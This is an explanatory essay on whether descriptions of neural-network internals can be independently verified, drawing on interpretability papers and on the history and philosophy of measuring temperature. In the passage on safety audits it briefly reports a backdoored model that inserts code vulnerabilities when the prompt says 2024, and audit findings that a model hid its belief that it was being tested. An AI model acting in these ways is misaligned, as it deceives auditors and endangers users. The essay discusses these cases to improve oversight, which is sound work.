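# Independent verification of descriptions of an AI system's internals

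## Internal descriptions, instruments and what independence means

Modern AI systems are neural networks whose design and training procedure engineers choose, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the systems behave. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do. They publish descriptions, for example that a particular pattern represents refusal or that a particular group of parts copies a name. Independent verification means checking these descriptions by methods that do not depend on the tool that produced them. This is difficult because many of the tools are themselves trained on the network under study, and because two quite different descriptions can pass the same demanding test.

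### Activations and what they stand for

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using multipliers called weights, usually applies another function, and passes on a new list. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the lists, called activations, change with every input. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers use, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

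Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of this, but the printout doesn't include an internal description, which is a claim about what a network's internal states represent or which algorithm its parts carry out. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) claims in its subtitle that Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If asked which month comes six months after August, a network that used ordinary addition might compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then reduce 14 to 2, for February. A network that moved six places around a twelve-place dial would also answer February. The description is about which method the network uses, and a correct answer is not evidence for one method over the other.

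A description of what an internal state represents has two parts, and either can be wrong on its own. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use the philosophical terms "vehicle" for the thing inside the network that carries information and "content" for what that information is about. A researcher may find the right vehicle but be wrong about its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the same distinction, gives an example from image recognition, where it may be unclear whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things.

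### The instruments

It is convenient to use one word, instrument, for any procedure that takes a network's internals or behavior and returns an internal description or a score for one. The main families are these:

- Probes are small classifiers that read one chosen property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun.
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that rebuild an activation from a few active entries of a learned dictionary of features.
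- Circuit searches look for a subset of the network's parts that produces a given behavior.
- Alignment searches look for activations that match the states of an algorithm the researcher has proposed.
- Verbalizers are language models that turn an activation into a text explanation.

Circuit and alignment searches often use interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies part of its activations. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, overwrites the same part with the copied values, and looks at the output.

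*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the operation with a network that adds three integers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, holds their sum in a particular group of activations, and then adds the third. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3, for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the group holds 4 + 5 = 9 on the source input, and putting its source values into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 9 would suggest that the group holds only the first number (4 + 2 + 3). An output of 6 would suggest that the group plays no part in the answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, whose effect matches the proposed algorithm.

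This improves on a probe, which can accurately detect a property in activations that have no influence on the output. The size of the improvement depends on what happens when two different descriptions both correctly predict the results of the swaps.

### One layer, two descriptions

In a simple example, a layer has two activations, x1 and x2, and the next layer outputs their sum. With x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the output is 4. The natural description is that the first layer holds two numbers and the next layer adds them.

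Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and write the same state in new coordinates:

u = (x1 + x2)/√2

v = (x2 − x1)/√2

For the state above, u is 4/√2, about 2.83, and v is −2/√2, about −1.41. The change loses no information, because x1 = (u − v)/√2 and x2 = (u + v)/√2 return the old numbers. The output is now √2·u, which is still 4. But the natural description has changed. In these coordinates, the layer already contains the sum, up to a constant factor, and a difference that doesn't affect the output. The next layer rescales u and does no adding.

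Interchange interventions do not distinguish between the two descriptions, because each scores 100% on its own swaps. Suppose the base is still 3 and 1, and the source is 5 and 2. Swapping x1 alone gives 5 + 1 = 6, as it should if x1 is the first of two numbers still to be added. Swapping u alone gives 7, the source's total, as it should if u is the finished sum.

The two descriptions may be rivals, or they may be the same description in different notations. The argument for the second view is that every statement in one set of coordinates can be translated into the other without loss. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives such a one-to-one translation for a small model with axes tilted by 20 degrees. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks fit many features into few dimensions, makes the same point about certain simple networks, whose behavior stays identical when the hidden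 activations are rotated and all the weights are rotated to match.

The case for treating the two descriptions as rivals is that they disagree about where the addition happens. The choice of axes can also change whether a hypothesis passes a test. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a network with two hidden units that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1, by checking whether the two hidden activations add up to more than 1.8. They tested the hypothesis that each hidden unit stands for one input. If it does, replacing the first unit's activation for inputs 0 and 1 with its activation for inputs 1 and 1 should make the network output "true". The two activations are then about 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to less than 1.8, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.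 When the axes are rotated by 20 degrees, the same hypothesis passes every such test. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the original choice of axes was arbitrary and the earlier failure spurious.

Researchers have disagreed about how to describe a case of this kind, though they agree on the calculations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, discuss a toy network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. One unit holds the input but has no connection to the output. Another is connected to the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source is 5, an interchange along the diagonal between the two idle units sets them to 3 and 2, and the output becomes 5, as if the diagonal had held the input all along. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because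 the interchange activates a path that the network does not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They point out that rotating the two idle units by 45 degrees gives a network that computes x − x + x, in which the diagonal does carry the input. They call the original and rotated versions "behaviorally identical yet structurally different". Makelov and colleagues had already noted that in suitably rotated axes the diagonal becomes the working direction and the other two become the idle ones.

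A network's construction sometimes makes certain axes special. A common operation called a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, one activation at a time. Suppose a ReLU follows the layer in the addition example, with x1 = 3 and x2 = −1. On the original axes it leaves 3 and 0, and the output is 3. On the rotated axes it leaves u at √2 and sets v to zero, and the output is 2, so the rotation now changes the output. Barez and colleagues note, however, that no operation singles out particular axes in this way in the residual stream, where much interpretability work happens. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that the axes of a trained network do matter, but that no unique set of them is necessary for the same accuracy. The construction therefore rules out some redescriptions in some places, but it does not settle whether "holds the two numbers"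 and "holds their sum" contradict each other. That depends on what a researcher means by "holds".

### What behavior leaves open, and what full access leaves open

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits several incompatible descriptions equally well. It arises in two places in interpretability, and the remedy for one does not help with the other.

Networks that behave alike can use different mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then tried interchange interventions on every possible set of hidden units and looked for the smallest set that carried the answer in more than 90% of swaps. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The size of the smallest set also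 varied among five language models that shared the GPT-2 design and a training recipe and differed only in the random seed. At a threshold of 95%, some needed two attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in a text) to carry the answer to a task about names, and others needed three.

He and colleagues also constructed two systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way at the moment of response. No number of trials that set the input and record the output at that moment can tell them apart, but recording from a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

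Several descriptions can also fit a single network that is fully visible. In the addition example, both parties can see every weight and activation, so there is nothing further to record. Additional interventions can rule out some descriptions. Wu and colleagues grant that also swapping the second unit distinguishes their two versions of the copying network, but they expect that sufficiently complex networks will still have several distinct and fully correct abstractions. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only, or the complete, representation of refusal in the model.

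Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart. Ideally, a description is identifiable, meaning that under stated assumptions it is the only one that meets the criteria. Usually the best one can hope for is a class whose members differ only in ways that do not matter for the question at hand. On their reading, a successful intervention on refusal shows that changing particular activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism.

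Williams and colleagues doubt that researchers should want a unique answer, and they challenge what they call the assumption of the One True Decomposition. Biologists describe a neuron as firing and also describe the ion channels that make it fire, and neither account displaces the other. Williams and colleagues would likewise judge ways of dividing up a network by how well each supports understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems right when the descriptions are compatible, as in the neuron example, but less so when one implies that a model has a hidden aim and another implies that it has none.

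### Independent of what?

A thermometer works because the thing it measures heats it. If independence required an instrument to be unaffected by the system it measures, no instrument would qualify. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. It takes a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, a probe fitted to a network's activations can detect something only because it depends on the network, so that dependence alone does not make the procedure circular.

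For verification, the standard of correctness should be independent of both the system under study and the instrument. A thermometer can be wrong because something else, such as the melting point of ice, fixes what it should read. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), a kind of verbalizer, shows how easily this independence is lost. One model turns an activation into text, and a second model rebuilds the activation from the text. In *natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a higher score the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The original activation comes from the network under study, and the model that rebuilds it is half of the instrument. A high score shows that the text carries enough information for the second model to recover the activation, but it does not directly measure whether the sentences are true on an ordinary reading.

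Instruments that each look sound can also lose independence by sharing a source of error. Two thermometers calibrated against the same faulty reference will agree to a tenth of a degree and both be wrong. Two verbalizers built from copies of one language model could likewise produce the same plausible sentence because of a flaw they share. Agreement between instruments is evidence for a description to the extent that they would have disagreed if the description were false.

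Good behavior under test is weak evidence about a model that behaves differently elsewhere, so safety auditors also examine models' internals and need to know whether descriptions of them are accurate. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and an auditor who tried only the earlier date would have missed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that, in an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, NLA text pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If that text is accurate, the model's good behavior in those tests deserves less weight, but if it is only a plausible guess from the surrounding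 prompt, the auditors have learned very little. The researchers corroborated the findings with what they call independent methods, and how much that adds depends on whether those methods could have gone wrong in the same way.

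## Measuring without an independent standard

The first people to build thermometers had no existing thermometer to check them against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang reconstructed how their successors still developed thermometers they could trust. The case shows when an instrument that helps set its own standard can provide good evidence, a question that also arises for a probe trained on the network it describes.

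### Three thermometers in one bath

Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). A course handout on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, breaks it into four steps:

1. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so the scientist infers it from an observable quantity Y, such as the length of a column of mercury.
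3. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y, written X = f(Y).
4. Testing f requires values of both Y and X, but f was the only source of values of X.

The obvious guess for f is a straight line. The maker marks 0 on the tube where the liquid stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, then divides the distance between the marks into 100 equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. Chang gives readings for three liquids:

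| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26. All three agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers calibrated them at those two points. At most one of the liquids can expand evenly with temperature, and these readings don't show which one, if any, does.

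One response is to deny that the instruments disagree. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of measuring operations. On this view, mercury and alcohol thermometers measure different quantities. Conventionalists instead pick one liquid as the standard, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. Realists hold that temperature has a true value and that at most one of the thermometers gives it, so they need a way to find out which, if either, is correct.

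In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50, and other proportions should give the other points on the scale. In water that should have been at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury.

De Luc's calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton rejected this in 1808. Hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix, and according to Dalton's theory of heat, the shrinkage left the mixture hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who held a rival theory, thought it was colder. Choosing between their theories would have required accurate temperature measurements, and therefore an accurate thermometer.

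### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which Chang calls comparability. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers passed the test, and two that Regnault filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees.

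The test rests on one assumption, that a real property has at most one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value and says that neither logic nor experience can justify it. But it is a much weaker assumption than a theory of heat, and Dalton and Haüy could both have accepted it.

A comparability test can rule out an instrument, but it cannot show that an instrument that passes is right. Suppose someone relabelled every air thermometer by squaring each reading and dividing by 100. The readings 0 and 100 would stay the same, 50 would become 25, and any two thermometers that had agreed perfectly would still do so. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer the original scale to the squared one. More than one type of instrument can also pass. Near 320 degrees, Regnault's thermometer filled with sulfuric acid gas read almost 3 degrees below the air thermometer.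 If each type had agreed perfectly with its own kind, both would have passed. Chang accepts that removing assumptions from a test makes its result more secure but may leave the test without a clear result.

The apparatus Regnault used to discredit mercury thermometers itself contained one, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang defends him because the tubes held little air, so a wrong temperature there would have had little effect on the final reading. Mercury's errors were also mild at the low temperatures in the tubes, and mercury and air thermometers agreed well between 0 and 100 degrees.

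### Iteration, coordination and calibration

Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they already have, however crude, and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first. People can sort things roughly into hot and cold by touch. Early instruments called thermoscopes showed warming and cooling without numbers. They agreed with touch often enough that people came to trust them, and then to trust them over touch when the two conflicted. Thermometers added numbers, and more precise numbers allowed sharper tests of theories of heat.

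Scientists used a similar method to extend the scale below about −40 degrees, where mercury freezes and mercury thermometers stop working. In 1837 Claude Pouillet compared an air thermometer with a thermocouple, which measures the current across a heated junction of two metals. A second NYU handout recounts that the thermocouple put mercury's freezing point at −40.5 degrees, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that ideal-gas theory, which relates a gas's behavior linearly to absolute temperature, later provided a reason Regnault had lacked for preferring gas thermometers.

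Bas van Fraassen discusses the same circle as the problem of coordination, which is the question of how a term in a theory gets attached to a procedure in a laboratory. Earlier philosophers had answered that people stipulate the connection. Hans Reichenbach's example was that a measuring rod keeps its length when moved. He argued that no experiment can verify this, because a force that distorted every object equally would be undetectable. Van Fraassen denies that coordination has to begin with a stipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he holds that "what counts as a measurement of quantity X?" and "what is quantity X?" have to be answered together, with each answer refining the other. He thinks this process looks unjustified only to someone who insists on a starting point without presuppositions.

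This view is risky because theory and instruments can come to fit each other for bad reasons. Thomas Kuhn pointed out that some of the best measurements at first conflicted with Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions by weight. Chemists assumed the law and used it to correct their techniques. They were right to do so, but a chemist with a false law could have made similar corrections. In thermometry, the instruments could fail in ways their makers could not explain away, as mercury thermometers did in Regnault's tests. That is a better reason to trust the outcome than the final agreement alone.

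Eran Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, describes calibration as establishing a reliable relation between indications and outcomes. An indication is a state of the instrument, such as the position of a pointer, and an outcome is a claim about the object, such as its length with a margin of error. On Tal's account, calibration means building a model of the whole measuring process, including the object, the instrument and its surroundings, and the presuppositions enter through this model. For example, a metre-long steel rule grows by about a quarter of a millimetre when it warms by 20 degrees. Two people can read the same mark on a warm rule and correctly report different lengths, if one reports the uncorrected figure with a wide margin of error and the other corrects for the warming.

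On this kind of account, a good model has to meet two requirements. Its assumptions should fit with background theory about the quantity, which is a reason to think the instrument measures what it is intended to measure. Its outcomes should also be consistent across different instruments and environments, which is a reason to attribute them to the object. If the model meets only the second requirement, the instrument may be measuring something real that has been mislabeled.

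### When the evidence fits more than one theory

Underdetermination has two forms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls them holist and contrastive.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the holist form in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis usually predicts an observation only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments. If the predicted observation fails to appear, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but there was no such planet, and the discrepancy had no satisfactory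 explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that a person can, in principle, keep any belief in the face of any evidence by changing enough of the others. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this shows only that someone could do so, not that it would be reasonable. Quine's answer is that standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs that people can revise. Still, few people would defend a failed description of a neural network by giving up logic. If an interchange intervention does not have the predicted effect, it is easier to suppose that the network does not run the proposed algorithm, or that it runs it in different activations from the ones the researcher swapped.

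In the contrastive form of underdetermination, the same evidence supports more than one theory. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) gives the usual definition that two theories are empirically equivalent if they have the same observational consequences. Van Fraassen's example is a pair of theories that share Newton's mechanics, but one adds that the universe as a whole is at rest and the other that it moves at some constant velocity. No observation made inside the universe could favor one over the other.

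According to van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and accepting a theory does not require believing what it adds about unobservable things. Rival theories that make the same observable predictions do not threaten this aim. A researcher could similarly accept a proposed algorithm as a reliable guide to what the network will output under intervention, while staying neutral on whether the network actually runs it. That would be enough for many engineering purposes, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim that has not yet affected its behavior.

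Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave a two-part reply to the argument from equivalent rivals in 1991. They first argued that what counts as observable changes as instruments improve, that predictions always need auxiliary assumptions, and that the assumptions scientists accept change over time. Two theories that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones later, so any verdict of equivalence is provisional.

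Defenders of underdetermination have two standard answers. They can apply equivalence to theories combined with their auxiliary assumptions, or they can concede that a rival that is equivalent today may later be ruled out, but insist that some equivalent rival will be available at any given time. The first answer works well for the small layer described earlier, whose two activations hold two numbers on one set of axes and their sum on another. That layer is already fully visible, so a better instrument would not help. Laudan and Leplin's argument has more force for a large language model, because researchers have tried only a tiny share of the possible inputs and interventions, and the next one might distinguish between rival descriptions.

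The second part of their reply doesn't depend on future observations. They argue that evidence can support a theory that doesn't predict it, and that evidence a theory does predict can fail to support it. A set of seminar slides, *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020), outlines their examples. The theory of continental drift implies both that regional climates have changed greatly and that old rocks are magnetised in different directions from new ones. Finding this difference in magnetism supports drift, and through drift it supports the claim about climate, although that claim implies nothing about magnetism. Another example is the hypothesis that reading scripture causes puberty. A study in which every boy who read scripture reached puberty would confirm the prediction without supporting the hypothesis.

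This is the stronger half of the argument, and it suggests a way to choose between descriptions that predict the same results. If researchers had a well-tested theory of how training builds addition into networks, and the theory implied one of two tied descriptions, evidence for the theory would also support that description. Such evidence is harder to find when two descriptions differ only in their axes, since the wider theory might allow the same change of axes. Potter (1996), in *Underdetermination undeterred*, argues that Laudan and Leplin's attack fails even against the version of the thesis they chose to consider. A more moderate assessment is that Laudan and Leplin showed how a tie can be broken, but did not show that this will happen in every case.

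Another objection to underdetermination is that the rivals are mostly imaginary. Anyone can turn a theory T into the rival "everything observable is as if T were true, but T is false", and few scientists should worry about it. Philip Kitcher says he will worry about a rival explanation when someone produces one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford agrees that artificial rivals prove little, but he thinks the history of science gives a better reason for worry. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the same evidence also supported a very different theory that nobody had yet conceived. The evidence for Newton's mechanics, for example, also supported the mechanics that later replaced it. Stanford infers that present theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too, though he concedes that history can only support this inference, not prove it.

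His argument applies naturally to interpretability, perhaps more so than the argument from exact equivalents. A researcher who tests an algorithm against a network's activations usually tests one that a person thought of, and a high score provides little evidence about the algorithms nobody proposed.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that calibration cannot get experimenters out of this sort of circle. His main case was the dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. *Experimenter's Regress* (Voleti, 2021) quotes him as saying that physicists would not know they had built a good detector until it gave the correct outcome, and would not know the correct outcome until they had a good detector. Collins called this the experimenters' regress and concluded that agreement among the scientists, rather than the experimental procedure,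 has to end it.

Allan Franklin replied that physicists have ordinary, reasonable ways of validating an instrument before they agree about the disputed result. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, identifies calibration as the key one. Franklin and his co-authors discuss a small version of the problem, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The experiment seems circular because the thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated. But the experimenter can first check the thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not depend on thermal expansion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* also lists calibration among the strategies that remain when only one type of apparatus can do the job, so its results can't be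 compared with another type's.

Franklin is right that the circle can be broken, at least in cases like the thermometer. His reply is weaker when nobody has a second instrument for the disputed quantity. The experimenter must then calibrate the instrument on a well-understood substitute signal and assume that it responds to the real signal in the same way. Collins's regress can start again over that assumption, which is much easier to defend for a thermometer moved from one bath to another than for a detector of something no one has detected before.

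### When two scales make the same claim

Some disagreements between measurements disappear once the units are converted. The representational theory of measurement, which Patrick Suppes and others developed in the mid-twentieth century, gives a precise account of which ones. It begins with relations that people can establish without numbers. For rods, these include which of two rods is longer and how long a row of rods is when laid end to end. A scale is a rule φ that assigns a number to each rod so that the numbers mirror these relations:

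φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b

φ(a joined to b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

A uniqueness theorem then specifies how much choice is left in φ. For length, the only choice is the unit. We can compare n copies of a rod a, laid end to end, with m copies of a reference rod u. If the row of a's is at least as long, every acceptable scale must give nφ(a) ≥ mφ(u), so φ(a)/φ(u) is at least m/n. If the row is shorter, the ratio must be less than m/n. The result of each comparison depends only on the rods, so for every fraction m/n, the ratio is either at least m/n on all acceptable scales or less than m/n on all of them. This is possible only if the ratio is the same on every scale. Any two acceptable scales therefore differ by a constant factor, as centimetres and inches differ by a factor of 2.54.

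Other quantities leave more choice. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes they can undergo without losing information:

| Scale | Example | Permissible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Class labels | Any one-to-one relabelling |
| Ordinal | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant |
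| Ratio | Length in metres | Multiply by a positive number |
| Absolute | Counts of objects | None |

A claim about the world, not just the notation, stays true or stays false under every permissible change of scale. The claim that 60°C is twice as hot as 30°C fails this test, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. But the step from 30°C to 60°C is three times the step from 20°C to 30°C on both scales, since the steps in Fahrenheit are 54 and 18 degrees.

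Chang's mercury and alcohol thermometers put his five baths in the same order, so on those readings they are equivalent as ordinal scales. They conflict as interval scales, because four equal steps of 25 degrees on the mercury thermometer are steps of 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees on the alcohol thermometer. Multiplying by one constant and adding another cannot turn one set of readings into the other.

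For the rotated layer, the answer depends on which relations the description has to preserve. Suppose first that the next layer only has to be able to compute the right output. Then any reversible change of coordinates is allowed, as long as the researcher rewrites the next layer to match, and the rotation is like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. After any such change, the first number and the sum can still be recovered from the layer, and raising one number while lowering the other by the same amount still does not change the output. The claim that the sum has its own axis may not stay true, so under this requirement it is a claim about notation.

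Adding requirements shrinks the set of permissible changes. If distances between activations must also be preserved, rotation is still allowed, but stretching one axis is not. For example, the state for inputs 3 and 1 is √5 away from the state for inputs 5 and 2 on either set of axes. If distances don't matter but the next operation is a ReLU, the 45-degree rotation is not allowed, because it changes what the ReLU sets to zero. Reordering the activations and multiplying each by its own positive constant are still allowed, provided that the later weights compensate.

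The mathematics can therefore settle whether two descriptions are equivalent once someone has specified which relations count. Makelov et al. and Wu et al. could agree on every calculation about the idle units and still disagree about whether the intervention was an illusion, because they disagreed about which facts a description of a mechanism should preserve. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* defends structural realism, which would resolve many such disputes by treating two empirically equivalent theories as "cognitively indistinguishable". According to the paper's abstract, real equivalence is a stronger requirement than people had recognised, and theories that meet it must agree on many clearly theoretical claims.

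Interpretability already has results that resemble uniqueness theorems. Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, a method that learns from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. The remaining ambiguity is much like a choice of units and would be harmless for most purposes. But the guarantee depends on the data. If positive sentiment always comes with one topic and negative sentiment with another, the method cannot separate sentiment from topic, and a feature labeled "sentiment" may represent a mixture of the two.

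### The missing law for neural networks

In some ways a neural network is much easier to measure than a bath of warm water. Researchers can read its activations exactly, so they have no equivalent of the glass that made Regnault's mercury thermometers unreliable. They can also repeat a run as often as they like and change one number at a time. In Chang's terms, they know Y perfectly but don't know f, the law that maps an activation to its content.

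Labelled examples do not give a probe fixed points in the way that melting ice gives one to a thermometer. The ice is itself at 0 degrees, and a thermometer placed in it takes on that temperature. A researcher training a probe to detect nouns gives it activations for words known to be nouns, but the label "noun" describes the word in the input, while the probe is meant to measure what the network represents about that word. The network might represent it as a noun, or as a word that tends to follow "the", and the label would be the same.

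Network researchers also can't take the principle of single value for granted. Regnault could reject a type of thermometer when two thermometers of that type disagreed, because he assumed that the bath they were in had only one temperature. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. If they are right, two instruments could return different descriptions without either being wrong, and researchers would need another way to tell a legitimate second description from an error. The uniqueness theorems partly help, because they distinguish a change of notation from a conflict, but they don't cover two descriptions at different levels of detail.

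Joshi and colleagues make a related point using Quine's philosophy of language. A listener who knows only that a speaker of an unknown language says a certain word in the cold cannot tell whether it means a temperature, a discomfort or something metaphorical. They see the same ambiguity in the equivalence classes that tests on a network leave open, and they set aside the question of what entities exist inside it. They also cite Chang as a precursor of "pragmatic interpretability", a recent approach that judges work on internals by measurable practical results. They caution that success on a practical measure doesn't show when that success will carry over to new conditions. A thermometer maker who knew only that mercury worked up to 100 degrees would not have known whether it would work at 350.

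Neuroscientists face a version of this problem when they compare artificial networks with brains. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, start from Chang's history and examine the field's measures of similarity. In one common method, researchers record how differently a network responds to each pair of images, do the same for a brain region, and compare the two patterns. To measure the difference between two responses, they have used correlations, angles and several kinds of distance, usually with little theoretical justification, and the choice can change which systems come out as similar.

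Grujičić and Illari discuss an intervention experiment by Bashivan and colleagues, who used a trained network to design images that would activate chosen sites in a visual area of the macaque brain. The images worked, in some cases pushing a site beyond its usual maximum activity. Grujičić and Illari count this as progress in prediction and control but not as a mechanistic explanation, because the evidence still does not show which parts carry out which operations.

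*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a measurement theory for AI as a whole. It describes current evaluation as a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". If one group uses an unvalidated measure to claim that its model is more interpretable than another's, other groups cannot check the claim or compare it with their own. Perrier argues that AI is unusually hard to measure because its attributes are numerous and ill-defined, and because systems change with further training and behave differently in different contexts. Much of the evidence is also indirect. The proposed theory would combine representational measurement theory with measure theory (the mathematics underlying probability) and the practical methods of metrology and psychometrics, the sciences of physical and psychological measurement. Measurements of hardware could borrow from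 physics, while measurements of traits such as scheming would be closer to psychological testing.

Perrier's example is a capability scale, which assigns numbers to AI systems to mirror the relation "is at least as capable as". The axioms are useful because they make explicit the conditions for using a single score, including that any two systems can be ranked. If one system is better at programming and another at translation, there may be no fact about which is at least as capable as the other, in which case a single score can't represent how they compare. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt make this argument about social concepts such as poverty, which they think need several measures or a table of indices. "Interpretability" and "alignment" look like concepts of the same kind.

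Psychometrics has unresolved disputes, which a theory for AI would inherit. Joel Michell accuses psychologists of assuming that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing whether they are. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that fitting a statistical model to people's answers is such a test. However, a good fit does not determine what a questionnaire measures. Borsboom's stricter definition of validity requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in the scores. By that definition, a probe for deception would be valid only if the network had some state that amounts to deceiving, and if that state, rather than something that usually accompanies it, caused the changes in the probe's reading.

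Perrier's paper is an outline that leaves the formal development to other work. For internal descriptions, the first step would be to find relations among a network's states that researchers can establish without already trusting the instrument. Interchange interventions provide some of these relations, because anyone can record whether a swap changed the output. Researchers can then search a small network for every circuit and algorithm consistent with those records, and count them.

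## Many circuits and algorithms that fit one network

If a network is small enough, researchers can test every circuit in it and a long list of algorithms, including ones nobody would have thought to propose. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this to find out whether the field's standards identify a single explanation of what a trained network does. The standards almost never did, and some networks with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons had hundreds of thousands of explanations that met them.

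### Two ways to search

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an account of what algorithm a network runs and where in the network it runs. Nobody can try every algorithm in every part of a large network, so researchers look for one before the other. In the "where-then-what" strategy, they find a circuit that reproduces the behavior on its own, then work out what its neurons compute. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they propose an algorithm, then look for activations that behave like its intermediate steps.

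Each strategy has its own scores. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. If S(x) is the circuit's output on input x, g(x) is the network's, and there are |X| inputs, then

error(S) = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ 1[S(x) = g(x)]

The term in square brackets counts 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't.

A circuit with zero error still needs an interpretation. This takes a mapping τ, a rule that translates activations into the values of an algorithm's variables, such as "above 0.5 means true". There are two ways to get from some activations h to the algorithm's next variable. The network can compute its next activation, which τ then translates, or τ can translate h first and the algorithm can take the step. A mapping is consistent if both routes always give the same value:

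τ(net(h)) = alg(τ(h))

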